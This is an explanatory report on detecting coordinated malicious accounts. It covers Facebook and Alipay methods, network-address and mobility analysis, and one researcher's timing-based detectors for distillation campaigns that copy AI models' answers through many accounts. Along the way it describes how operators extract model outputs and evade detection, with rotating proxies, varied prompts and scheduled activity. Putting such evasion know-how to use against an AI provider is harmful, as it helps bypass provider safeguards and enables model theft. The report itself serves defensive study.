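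The method also limits sellers who know how it works. Beutel and colleagues give an example in which a detectable group is at least 20 accounts (*n*) liking the same five Pages (*m*) within a week. A seller with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on the first four Pages. After that, no more than 19 of them, or about three a day, can like any further Page that week without completing a detectable group.

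CopyCatch relied on the fact that a user can like a Page only once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that people repeat, such as logging in. In their system, SynchroTrap, two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The object can be a Page, an app, a followed account or a network address. The similarity of two accounts over a week is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions:

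$$\text{Sim}(A,B) = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{actions}_A + \text{actions}_B - \text{matches}}$$

If one account logs in ten times through an address, another logs in eight times through the same address, and six of the logins match, their similarity is six matches divided by 12 distinct logins, or 0.5. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, which Facebook keeps secret, and treats each connected component as a group. Facebook's staff found that almost every account in groups of more than 200 was malicious, so the system discards smaller groups.

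In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed 99% to 100% of them, depending on the type of action. The login version is the most relevant to AI because it needed only the account, the time and the network address. It found 321 campaigns with 564,000 accounts, and Facebook's other detectors had caught only about 12,000 of those accounts. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed.

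### Webmail and payment accounts

Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015) dropped the time requirement in *EvilCohort*. They studied a webmail service on which spammers used networks of infected computers to log in to many accounts. They linked accounts that had shared IP addresses on a given day, with stronger links for more shared addresses, and then used the Louvain method to find groups. Before linking the accounts, they removed those that had used only a few addresses. The table shows how one day's results changed with this threshold.

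| Address threshold | Accounts flagged | Known spam accounts found | Flagged accounts judged innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135,602 | 58% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 77,910 | 30.4% | 3% |
| 10 | 25,490 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| 65 | 1,331 | 0.7% | 0% |

Grouping accounts reduced wrong flags. Flagging every account that had used ten or more addresses would have been wrong 32% of the time, compared with 1.7% for groups at the same threshold. But recall was low, and the test was generous because it counted a whole group as malicious if a tenth of its accounts were known spammers.

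At a threshold of ten, precision was 59% for groups and 98% for accounts. Of the 116 groups, 48 were false, but these had only nine accounts on average, compared with about 370 in the true groups. Stringhini and colleagues suspect that the false groups came from computers that shared a connection whose address kept changing.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection*, had a program learn how much weight to give each type of attribute when detecting malicious accounts. They studied new accounts at Alipay, a Chinese payment app, using six types of attribute, including phone numbers, SIM identifiers and device fingerprints. Scoring each account by the size of its connected group gave an AUC of only 0.67 to 0.69. This method picked out the largest gangs, but many malicious accounts were in small groups.

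A neural network trained on accounts that Alipay had labelled reached 0.88 to 0.90, even though it treated all attribute types alike. The full system learned a separate weight for each type and reached 0.92 to 0.94. It gave the most useful type 44% of the total weight and the least useful about 1%. Most of the improvement over group size therefore came from the labels and other account information, with a smaller gain from weighting the attribute types separately.

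Alipay used the system to flag the 10,000 highest-scoring new accounts each day, and its security staff eventually judged over 98% of them malicious. These were the easiest cases, so precision was probably lower further down the list. An AI provider would also have less data, because an API request includes no SIM or handset identifier. The provider would have only the card, the address and whatever the customer gave at sign-up.

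A later Facebook system, *Deep Entity Classification*, also learns from labelled accounts, and its designers stress that features must be hard for attackers to manipulate. By 2026 AI companies were using similar evidence. Anthropic reported that shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked the accounts that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used to copy Claude's answers.

### What could serve as the shared object

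Cao and colleagues give two reasons why malicious accounts on Facebook act together. Their operators have limited machines and addresses, and their customers want a certain number of Likes or followers for a particular target by a deadline. Operators who misuse AI also have limited machines and money, but their accounts often have no common target. Someone who collects a model's answers can give each account different questions at different hours, while anyone who sells Likes for a Page has to send accounts to that Page.

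A detector for AI accounts would therefore need another object. These are the most plausible ones:

| Possible object | What a match might mean | Who else would match |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | one operator's machines | offices, universities, customers of the same privacy service |
| Newly released model | an operator moving all its accounts at once | everyone who tries a new model on launch day |
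| Private or rarely used model | accounts with access to the same private project | colleagues |
| Start of the prompt, stored as a code | one script running on many accounts | users of a popular app or template |
| Promotional offer | one person claiming free credit repeatedly | anyone who saw the offer |

The network address has the best evidence behind it, because the login version of SynchroTrap worked using only that. The address would probably be less useful for API traffic, much of which comes from servers at the same few cloud providers.

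When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half of the campaign's traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But honest customers also switch quickly to new models, so a switch on launch day is weak evidence unless the accounts have something else in common.

The start of the prompt is the closest equivalent to a Facebook Page. Anthropic describes variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A provider could look for such variations by comparing codes like the ones in the Mooncake trace, without anyone reading the text. But changing one word near the beginning changes every code after it, so an operator who varies the prompt slightly would escape detection. The codes are also closer to content than most usage metadata.

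Of these objects, the Chutes trace records only the model, so outside researchers can't easily test the others.

### False links and missing links

Honest users often share attributes. At Facebook, a few IP addresses each had more than 100,000 users a day. Liu and colleagues describe a connected group at Alipay with 20 normal accounts and 7 malicious ones, so flagging the whole group would have given a precision of 26%.

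Families are difficult because two parents and a teenager may share a card, a tablet and a home address, and all three matches reflect the single fact that they live together. A minimum group size excludes families but not universities, where thousands of students use one campus network. On the night before a deadline, those students may all be asking about the same assignment, so even a time requirement won't separate them from a campaign. Company accounts are easier to recognize if the company buys a workspace, because the provider then knows that the accounts belong together. If employees open individual accounts on a company card, those accounts look much like an operator's.

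Raising the minimum size also excludes smaller groups. Facebook's minimum of 200 suited sellers of Likes, who need many accounts, but it would miss a firm that uses forty accounts to copy a model, or a small group of scammers.

The opposite error comes from accounts that share no attribute. Of the 22 groups that Beutel and colleagues checked, 13 came from malicious browser extensions that had hijacked the accounts of real people, each with their own device and phone number. Facebook could still find these accounts because they liked the same Pages. An AI log may contain nothing comparable to a shared Page that would link such accounts.

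Operators who buy or steal AI accounts often have to run them from somewhere, and that can link the accounts. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbot access into an unofficial API. Of the 1,588 routes to a model that they traced in the code, 304 could choose or rotate between accounts. Accounts that all connect through the operator's own server share its address, but giving each account a separate proxy removes that link. Operators can also vary the type of account, which Anthropic found made a campaign by Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, harder to recognise as a single operation.

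Linked accounts can serve users with different purposes. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the traffic of a copying campaign with requests from unrelated customers. Grouping those accounts would be correct, but it wouldn't show that all their users took part in the copying.

Hijacked accounts call for a narrower response than a ban, because the owner is a victim. SynchroTrap cancels only the actions that match those of other accounts in the group. An AI provider could similarly block sessions from the operator's server, cancel any stolen keys and let the owner keep the account.

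## Does mobility analysis carry over to AI accounts?

Mobility analysis carries over to AI accounts only in part. Researchers have used the masts listed in call detail records to work out people's homes, workplaces and travelling companions. AI logs record network addresses instead of masts. A network address is a poor guide to where a person is, especially if that person is hiding, but a series of addresses can still be good evidence that the same person or group controls two accounts.

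### What masts show about a person

González, Hidalgo and Barabási (2008), in *Understanding individual human mobility patterns*, followed 100,000 phone users for six months through the masts that handled their calls and texts. The average mast covered about three square kilometres. To measure how widely each person ranged, they used the radius of gyration, the typical distance between a person's recorded positions and the centre of all those positions:

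$$r_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{\text{centre}}|^2}$$

This radius almost levelled off because people kept returning to the same places. If they had wandered at random, it would have kept growing steadily. The chance that someone was back where the records first placed them peaked after 24, 48 and 72 hours. People also visited some places far more often than others. One user's phone was at one of just two masts in 163 of 186 readings taken two hours apart.

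Those two favourite places are usually home and work, which can be told apart by time of day. *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection* (de Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with the place where a person spent most of each hour. The place with the largest share of the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., averaged over about four weeks, is labelled home if that share is high enough. For work, the method uses weekdays from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. With smartphone GPS data from the larger of two test groups, 97% of the homes labelled under the strictest setting were correct, but nearly two in five people got no label. Under a looser setting, 93% were correct and only 4% of people got no label. Accuracy for workplaces reached 88%.

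Call records are much sparser, and the results are worse. *Evaluation of home detection algorithms on mobile phone data* (Pappalardo, Ferres and colleagues, 2021) tested several rules against the real addresses of 65 phone company employees in Chile. A guess counted as right if it was one of the three masts nearest the person's home. The best rule picked the mast each phone used most between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. on weekdays. It was right for 69% of people when it used records of the phone's internet traffic, some of which the phone generates by itself, such as when it fetches email. On call records, no rule did better than 51%. All 65 people worked during the day, so the study didn't measure how badly the rules do on night workers.

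A chat account's log is closer to the call records, because it normally has an entry only when somebody decides to send a request.

### From masts to network addresses

When someone uses a chat account by hand, the sequence of IP addresses probably looks much like a phone's sequence of masts. It might include a home broadband address in the evening, an office network during the day and a mobile network in between. The usual evening address is a reasonable guess for home, although broadband companies sometimes give a household a new IP address, which can look like a move.

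The path of a shared account, such as a relay's, is more like a banknote's than a phone's. González and colleagues contrast the two because a banknote follows whoever holds it at the time. A program on a rented server may use the same address for months, wherever its owner goes.

A provider normally locates an IP address by looking it up in a commercial database, but coverage varies a lot between databases. *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) checked 52,784 addresses belonging to internet routers, not users, against four of these databases. Three had a location for more than 92% of the addresses, while the fourth, MaxMind, had one for only 46%.

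An entry in the database can also be wrong or very vague. *Where's Waldo Library?* (2026), which uses such databases to look for the addresses of public libraries, notes that they may place millions of addresses near a single location. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026) reports that earlier accuracy tests found meaningful errors but relied mostly on fixed broadband in North America and Europe. Their error rates may not hold for someone on a mobile network in Nigeria. It seems safest to treat the country as a useful hint and the city as a much weaker one.

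Even a perfect database would locate the connection, not the person using it. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server elsewhere, so the provider sees the server's address instead of the user's. Many of these servers sit in data centres, which makes them fairly easy to recognise. A residential proxy is harder to spot because it sends traffic through somebody else's home broadband, so the database may correctly locate that home while the user is somewhere else.

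Mobile networks can make users' locations look wrong even when no one is trying to hide. They often put many subscribers behind one public IP address, which may appear to be in a distant city where the operator connects to the internet. Strangers then seem to be in the same place, and a subscriber whose phone gets a new address can seem to travel hundreds of kilometres while staying still.

### Guessing a time zone from the daily rhythm

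If the address is no help, the hours of use may be. Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, inferred the time zones of communities on the discussion site Reddit from nothing but the number of comments in each hour. Their simplest rule assumes that activity is lowest at 4 a.m. local time. If *h* is the quietest hour in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the time zone is

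$$\text{offset} = \big((4 - h + 12) \bmod 24\big) - 12$$

The table gives a week of requests from four invented accounts, all run from Jakarta, which is seven hours ahead of UTC.

| Hours (UTC) | Office staff | Night shift | Scheduled program | Chatbot with foreign customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00–02 | 38 | 22 | 700 | 410 |
| 02–04 | 96 | 5 | 700 | 350 |
| 04–06 | 71 | 0 | 700 | 260 |
| 06–08 | 104 | 3 | 700 | 190 |
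| 08–10 | 88 | 19 | 700 | 170 |
| 10–12 | 45 | 31 | 688 | 240 |
| 12–14 | 52 | 40 | 700 | 380 |
| 14–16 | 41 | 66 | 700 | 470 |
| 16–18 | 15 | 98 | 700 | 520 |
| 18–20 | 4 | 91 | 700 | 540 |
| 20–22 | 1 | 83 | 700 | 510 |
| 22–24 | 9 | 47 | 700 | 450 |
| Inferred time zone | UTC+7 | UTC−1 | UTC−7 | UTC−5 |

The office staff are quietest between 20:00 and 22:00, so *h* is 21, the midpoint. Then 4 − 21 + 12 is −5, which becomes 19 on a 24-hour clock. Subtracting 12 gives +7, which is correct.

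The other three answers are wrong. The night shift sleeps around midday, so it is estimated to be in the middle of the Atlantic. The program sends 50 requests an hour around the clock, and its only dip comes from a brief outage. The chatbot's requests follow the waking hours of its customers, most of whom are in the eastern United States.

A provider could avoid the program's error by not guessing when the dip is so small. The chatbot's dip is also fairly shallow, because some of its customers are always awake. But the night shift's pattern is as clear as the office's, so an analyst couldn't tell from the counts that the guess was wrong.

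For 1,134 Reddit communities with known locations, the 4 a.m. rule was off by about an hour on average and exactly right for 22%. Comparing a community's whole daily pattern with those of communities in known time zones worked better, with an average error of about half an hour and 74% exactly right. Random guesses were off by 4.6 hours.

Some of the largest errors came from communities whose members were not in the place they discussed. The Pyongyang community, for instance, followed the daily rhythm of foreigners discussing North Korea. A relay's accounts have the same problem, since their busy hours depend on when its customers are active.

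Della Negra and colleagues make no claim about individual users, whose habits vary much more. A single account may have six or seven hours with no requests at all, so it has no single quietest hour. The researchers describe activity patterns as difficult to counterfeit, which is plausible when thousands of people post independently, but much less so when one operator runs forty accounts and can schedule them all to stop sending requests at 4 a.m. Chicago time.

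Even a correct time zone spans many countries. UTC+1 includes Denmark, Italy, Algeria and Cameroon, and office hours at UTC+8 fit Beijing, Singapore, Manila and Perth equally well. Two accounts that are inactive during the same hours therefore share that pattern with a large share of the platform's accounts.

### A Russian campaign behind VPNs

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an address in Israel. It concludes that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". The operators used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on access from Russia, so a simple IP address lookup would normally have pointed to another country.

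OpenAI did not say what technical evidence, if any, it had for the location. The evidence it published came mostly from content. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. The institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

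The daily rhythm would hardly have helped to tell Israel from Moscow. They are on the same time in summer and an hour apart in winter, which is about the average error of the 4 a.m. rule. The days of the week might have been more useful, because Israel's weekend is Friday and Saturday and Russia's is Saturday and Sunday. But that would only have been a hint, and a careful operator could work on Sundays.

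### Accounts that move together

The third phone method compares two phones to see whether the same person uses both. Criminals often carry a personal phone and a cheap one they plan to throw away, and the Hariri investigators matched such pairs by the masts they used. *Establishing phone-pair co-usage by comparing mobility patterns* (Bosma, Dalm and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of matching into a statistical test.

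They put the records of both phones in order of time and pick out each "switch", where a record from one phone is followed directly by a record from the other. For each switch, a program takes the distance between the masts, the time between the records and the speed needed to get from one to the other. It scores how well these fit a single user, then combines a day's scores into one. The last step converts this score into a likelihood ratio:

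$$LR = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{same user})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{different users})}$$

Bosma and colleagues built the test on data from 18 people who each carried three phones, and checked it on the call records of 22 others. The strongest results from a day of records were typically about 57 to 1 in favour of a single user and 78 to 1 against. If a throwaway phone belongs to one of 100 equally likely people, a ratio of 57 raises the probability for one of them from 1% to about 37%, which is a good lead but far from proof. A simpler measure, the average distance between the phones at each switch, worked about as well.

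The test has limits that also matter for AI accounts. Two people who travel together look the same as one person with two phones. The researchers also excluded days on which a phone moved less than 10 kilometres in total, because two stationary phones provide little evidence. Suspects may also behave differently from the volunteers, a problem Leibbrandt (2024) set out to study in *A Robustness Analysis of Phone-Pair Co-usage Evaluation Methods using Behavioral Modeling*.

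For AI accounts, the simplest equivalent is the share of time two accounts spend on the same network address. *Fusion of Mobile Device Signal Data Attributes Enables Multi-Protocol Entity Resolution* (2019) defines a similar measure for radio signals and corrects it for periods when one of the two sources is silent. If two accounts were both active in 40 hours of a week and shared an address in 36 of them, they would score 0.9. But two colleagues who never leave the office network would score 1, so the useful evidence is in the changes of address.

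Suppose 50,000 of a platform's accounts use the same VPN service, which has 500 exit servers and assigns each account one at random every day. Two unrelated accounts then have a 1 in 500 chance of sharing a server on a given day. The table shows how many false matches the platform should expect if it looks for accounts that shared a server several days in a row.

| Days in a row | Blind search: false pairs among all accounts | Seed expansion: false matches to one known account |
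|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 million | 100 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.02 | fewer than one in a million |

If one campaign account is known, another account that shared two of its changes of server would be striking. A search that didn't start from a known account would need about four shared changes. For much the same reason, a few times and places are usually enough to single out one phone.

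Real figures would be less favourable, because people don't choose servers at random. Many pick the same popular countries, and when a server fails, the VPN may move thousands of customers to the same replacement within minutes. As with other shared attributes, a change should therefore count for less if many accounts made it at the same time.

Genuine pairs can also fail to match. *Retrieving Similar Trajectories from Cellular Data at City Scale* (2019) gives an example of two people who moved together but whose phones, on different companies' networks, connected to completely different masts. Likewise, one person's laptop on Wi-Fi and phone on mobile data can have different addresses on the same desk. People also don't always carry both devices. When *Empirical Characterization of Mobility of Multi-Device Internet Users* (2020) compared the paths of people's phones and laptops, just over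 two-thirds of users had a moderate or strong match. Requiring identical address sequences would therefore miss many accounts that share a controller.

The phone test can also provide evidence that two phones belong to different people, but most of that evidence is lost with AI logs. If two phones are more than 25 kilometres apart within 15 minutes, one person is very unlikely to be carrying both. But one operator can easily run one AI account through a proxy in Warsaw and another through a proxy in São Paulo at the same moment. If the operator gives each account its own permanent proxy, there are also no shared movements to find.

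Shared changes of address are therefore the most useful signal to take from mobility research, provided that few other accounts made the same changes. A shared evening address is also useful because it is more specific than an office network, though a family would match too. Address lookups and time zones are better for checking a customer's claims than for finding a person. If a customer claims to be a small business in Ohio but is busiest in the middle of the night there, the provider can ask why, since there may be an innocent reason.

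## What does the timing of requests reveal about who controls an account?

The timing of requests can show that one program is sending work through several accounts, even if those accounts share no payment card, device or network address. A single piece of software usually still decides which account sends each request, and this leaves a timing pattern in the provider's log. The pattern doesn't identify who runs the software or for what purpose.

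Khilar tested how much this pattern reveals, using only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished. Real cases had suggested the idea. In one, Anthropic took the coordinated timing of DeepSeek's accounts as a sign of "load balancing", but it has not published its detection methods.

Khilar, an independent researcher working alone, wrote all the test campaigns, so the detectors have never been tested on a campaign known to be real. As a safeguard, Khilar recorded predictions before each experiment, and 52 of the 68 held. Of the 16 predictions tested on two hours of real production traffic that Khilar had not looked at before, only 10 held, compared with 42 of the other 52.

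### Workers, dispatchers and turn-taking

Someone copying a model's answers usually runs several copies of a program, called workers, at once. A typical worker sends a question, waits for the whole answer, saves it and then sends the next question. Workers don't need their own accounts, because client software called a dispatcher chooses which account or key sends each request. It may choose at random, go down a list in order or pick the least busy account. Spreading requests this way keeps each account below its limits.

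Suppose three workers share six accounts, every answer takes three seconds, and the workers never pause. The dispatcher goes down the list. A dot marks each second an account is waiting for an answer.

| Account | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ● | | | | ● | ● |
| B | ● | ● | | | | ● |
| C | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| D | | ● | ● | ● | | |
| E | | | ● | ● | ● | |
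| F | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Total busy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the six accounts in the table is busy half the time, but exactly three are busy at any moment because there are only three workers. When one account goes idle, another starts, whereas six unrelated users would sometimes all be busy and sometimes all be idle. Taking turns is nearly the opposite of what lockstep detectors like Facebook's look for.

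Khilar measures turn-taking with the occupancy ratio. If *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account *i*, and *N* is the total for the group, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

Variance measures how much a quantity fluctuates. For independent accounts, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so *R* is 1. *R* falls below 1 if accounts take turns, because their fluctuations partly cancel, and rises above 1 if they tend to be busy at the same time. In the table, *R* is 0 because the total never changes.

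Real workers pause between requests, so the total varies a little. Suppose *K* workers share *M* accounts, each worker independently has a request in progress a fraction *p* of the time, and the dispatcher picks accounts at random. The ratio then follows in three steps:

1. Each worker adds one request to the total with probability *p*, so the variance of the total is *Kp*(1−*p*).
2. Each worker is using any particular account with probability *p*/*M*. The variance for that account is *K*(*p*/*M*)(1−*p*/*M*), and adding up all *M* accounts gives *Kp*(1−*p*/*M*).
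3. Dividing the first result by the second cancels *Kp*, which leaves

$$R = \frac{1-p}{1-p/M}$$

Suppose 8 workers share 40 accounts. If each worker waits four seconds for an answer and then pauses for one second, it is busy 80% of the time, so an average of 6.4 requests are in progress. The variance of that total is 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28, while the variances of the individual accounts add up to 8 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 6.27, a ratio of about 0.2. The total typically strays from its average by about 1.1. If the accounts were independent but fluctuated as much individually, it would stray by about 2.5.

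Because *K* cancels, the ratio depends on how busy the workers are, not how many there are. Khilar estimates their number separately by multiplying the group's rate of requests by the average length of a worker's cycle. In the example, the group sends 1.6 requests a second and each cycle takes five seconds, which gives eight workers.

Two things could distort the ratio *R*. Unrelated people tend to use a service at the same times of day, which makes the total fluctuate more. Khilar removes such slow trends by cutting the log into short blocks, for example of 20 seconds, and subtracting each block's average. A crowded server also slows everyone's answers at once, so unrelated accounts briefly look busy together. This can raise *R* but not lower it, so it can't make honest users look as if they were taking turns.

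### Rings and hand-offs

A dispatcher that cycles through one shared list of accounts leaves a second pattern. In the example with 8 workers, it uses a new account every 0.625 seconds and returns to the first after 25 seconds. Accounts next to each other on the list are busy at almost the same time, since one starts while the other is still waiting for its answer. Accounts half the list apart are almost never busy together. Khilar compares this to a spotlight moving around a ring.

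The provider doesn't know the order of the list, but it can infer one that fits by measuring which accounts tend to be busy at the same time. On the test server, this recovered the client's own list of accounts. An investigator could then predict which account the dispatcher would use next after a ban. The ring also appears when the sender doesn't wait for answers, so it can expose a relay whose occupancy ratio looks normal.

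The third pattern comes from dispatchers in which each worker goes down the list of accounts separately. Soon after an answer finishes on account 12, the same worker sends its next request from account 13. If this happens repeatedly, the logs show requests from account 13 regularly following answers on account 12, a pattern that unrelated users would not produce. When the workers share one list, each worker's next account is further down, because the other workers take accounts in the meantime. With eight workers, it is eight places down on average.

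Refused requests can also reveal hand-offs between accounts. Many services refuse requests from an account that has reached its limit, and some dispatchers respond by switching to another account. The provider issues the refusals, so it knows exactly when to look for a switch. In Khilar's tests, another account from the same group often started within 0.3 seconds of a refusal, far more often than chance would explain.

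### The test servers

Khilar first tried the detectors on a small open model running on a single graphics card. In the main runs, about 700 accounts sent the model requests for 40 to 60 minutes at a time. Most accounts belonged to simulated people, and the rest to planted groups of 4 to 40 accounts. Some of these groups used LiteLLM, a common open-source program for routing requests, and others used OpenAI's client library.

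A classifier correctly identified the type of dispatcher behind all 12 groups in a repeat of the first experiment and behind 11 of 12 on an overloaded server. In a later run with two copies of the model and a limit on each account, it correctly identified all 12 in both halves. That run included five dispatchers Khilar had not tried when setting the thresholds, and the classifier flagged all five. It also estimated the number of workers, usually to within half a worker.

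These scores are not recall rates, because for some planted campaigns the theory predicted that timing would reveal nothing, and the correct label was "none". The simulated people were also easier to rule out than real customers would turn out to be. In random groups of 40 simulated people, the occupancy ratio averaged almost exactly 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. LiteLLM's random dispatcher gave 0.096 in one run.

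### Starting from known accounts

Khilar's most useful result is on seed expansion, which means starting from a few known accounts and looking for others under the same control. The program gives every other account three scores. The first is high if the account tends to be busy when the known accounts are idle. The second is high if its requests often start within a second of the end of an answer to a known account, or if the known accounts' requests often follow its answers that closely. The third is high if it is busy at the same moments as the known accounts.

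The program chooses the best score without any input about the type of dispatcher. It hides each known account in turn, checks which score ranks the hidden account highest, and then uses that score for all other accounts.

The table shows the results on the test servers when the program was given 20% of a group's accounts. The middle column is the AUC after 20 minutes. The last column is the precision in a full run with 703 accounts if an investigator takes as many top-ranked accounts as the group contains.

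| How the dispatcher chose accounts | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Honest company, at random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each request sent from two accounts at once | 0.98 | not reported |
| By a code computed from the task | 0.94 | not reported |
| Campaign, at random | 0.92–0.95 | 0.72 |
| Each worker goes down its own list | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Next account after a refusal | 0.79–0.81 | not reported |
| One shared list | 0.72 | not reported |
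| Same account for 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 | not reported |
| Least busy account | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Software agents that kept one account for a whole task scored about 0.5, no better than chance. A shared list does poorly here because each account is linked mainly to its neighbours on the ring and may be far from a known account, so searching for the ring itself works better.

The strongest results also held on real traffic. Khilar planted simulated groups among the real accounts in three hours of the Chutes trace, using the answer times from each hour. With 1,611 to 3,069 accounts active, the program started from 20% of a group and reached an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for the first four types in the table.

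But even at an AUC of 0.97, on average 3% of unrelated accounts rank above a given campaign account. That is about 20 accounts on the test server, but 3,000 on a platform with 100,000 active accounts. A large provider would need to narrow the list first, for example to accounts that use the same model, or find more evidence about the accounts near the top.

The known accounts could come from a shared payment card or from an alarm based on the content of requests. If they come from a card, timing could then help find accounts that don't share it. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that one content-based alarm flagged only 12–31% of a campaign's accounts, but 94–100% of the accounts it flagged did belong to the campaign. In those tests, campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts examined. At 2.5% or less, no detector was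 both reliable and sensitive, so the alarm may not provide a starting point when campaign accounts are rare.

Mistakes among the known accounts have a modest effect. When half of those accounts didn't belong to the campaign, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15. Khilar expects far fewer mistakes among real starting points, partly because Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. But *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, attributes that figure to a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The report doesn't give an error rate for the bans, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many banned accounts would be good starting points.

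The same report says Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. Seed expansion is fast enough to be useful in that time. After ten minutes on the test servers, the AUC was already between 0.82 and 0.98 for the four types that worked best. Seed expansion might find accounts that the first alarm missed, although those accounts may now have less to collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers obtain by about 90 to 99%.

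### Blind search on real traffic

Without a known account, the provider has to compare every account with every other and look for a ring. The difficulty is that unrelated accounts sometimes seem to move together by chance, and more accounts produce more coincidences. Watching for longer helps, because coincidences average out. Khilar's estimate of the time needed is

$$T > \frac{\kappa^2 N \tau_c}{\theta_1^2}$$

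Here *N* is the number of accounts in the search, and *θ*₁ is the strength of the ring. The correlation time *τ*c is the number of seconds over which an account's current activity helps predict its later activity. The constant *κ* adjusts for large differences between accounts and has to be measured. The time required doubles if the number of accounts doubles, and falls to a quarter if the ring is twice as strong.

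On the test servers, *κ* was about 1.9 and *τ*c was 1.56 seconds. With those values, finding a strong ring among 100,000 accounts would take about 3.4 hours, but finding rings in real traffic was much harder.

Khilar first tested the method on real data with the WildChat conversations, which contain 1.96 million requests from 178,724 network addresses, but had to estimate when each request started. Over six-hour periods, random groups of addresses looked independent, as they should, with no occupancy ratios below 0.85. The same held for groups from one country, with or without the same browser. But 3.8% of groups of the heaviest users fell below 0.85, as did about 30% of groups in one-hour periods. A search through 5,528 groups found nothing that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Because the start times were estimated, WildChat is a weak test of the method, but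 the results show that a threshold set on simulated users can fail on real ones.

The Chutes trace needed no such estimates. Khilar used one hour to adjust the detectors, then froze the code and ran it on the other two. Random groups of 40 real accounts caused few alarms. In any hour, at most 1 in 200 groups of light users caused one, compared with 1 to 8 in 200 groups of heavier users. Some of those alarms may have been correct because the groups happened to include accounts that shared a dispatcher. The classifier also named 10 of the 11 planted groups correctly in every hour.

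Blind search did not find the planted ring among all the accounts in any of the three hours. The formula had also underestimated the required time, because real accounts vary more than simulated ones. Khilar used the first hour to raise *κ* to about 3.2, which makes the required time nearly three times longer.

A search based on hand-offs merged unrelated accounts into one group, because some of the largest accounts on the platform finish a request every few milliseconds. Almost any other account's request therefore starts just after one of theirs ends, and the search counted these coincidences as hand-offs. It still found nearly all the accounts in two kinds of planted group, but no more than a quarter of those in any other kind.

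In the first hour, however, the search for rings found a group of 46 real accounts that Khilar had not planted. Each had completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to one model. If a program had assigned the same requests to accounts at random, the counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14. Random assignment would almost never produce counts this even, but a program assigning requests to each account in turn would. The classifier, which Khilar had not adjusted on real traffic, labelled the group as a relay using its accounts in rotation.

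The planned test missed a similar relay of 56 accounts in the third hour. Khilar found it in a second search, which covered only the 867 heavier users instead of all 3,069 active accounts. Each of the 56 accounts had completed between 167 and 175 requests.

The formula explains fairly well why one relay was easier to find. For the first relay, *θ*₁ was 6.8 and *τ*c was 5.3 seconds, so a search of all 3,014 accounts should take 3.2² × 3,014 × 5.3 / 6.8² seconds, or about 59 minutes.

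| Relay | Accounts searched | Predicted time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 accounts | 891 heavier users | 18 minutes | found at 20 minutes |
| 46 accounts | all 3,014 | 59 minutes | found at 60 minutes |
| 56 accounts | 867 heavier users | 29 minutes | found at 60 minutes |
| 56 accounts | all 3,069 | 102 minutes | not found within the hour |

Khilar made this comparison after finding the relays, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction recorded in advance, although the value of *κ* came from a planted ring, not from these relays. The planted rings the search missed had a strength of only about 2.7, so by the same formula they would have needed around six hours. On a platform with 100,000 active accounts, even a ring as strong as the first relay would take about 33 hours to find. A blind search on a large platform therefore suits campaigns that last for days, and it should probably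 cover one type of account at a time.

Thresholds don't transfer well from one hour to another either. On the test servers, ordinary users almost never scored more than six standard deviations above chance, but in the third hour of the Chutes trace, 4% of random groups of heavier users exceeded that score. Khilar concludes that each platform should set its thresholds from its own past traffic.

### Confirming a link with secret delays

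A provider that suspects one worker is using two accounts can also run an experiment. For each request on one account, it secretly flips a coin and delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds if the coin lands heads. If the same worker sends its next request from the other account, that request will also arrive late after heads but not after tails. The timing of an unrelated user's requests will not depend on the coin.

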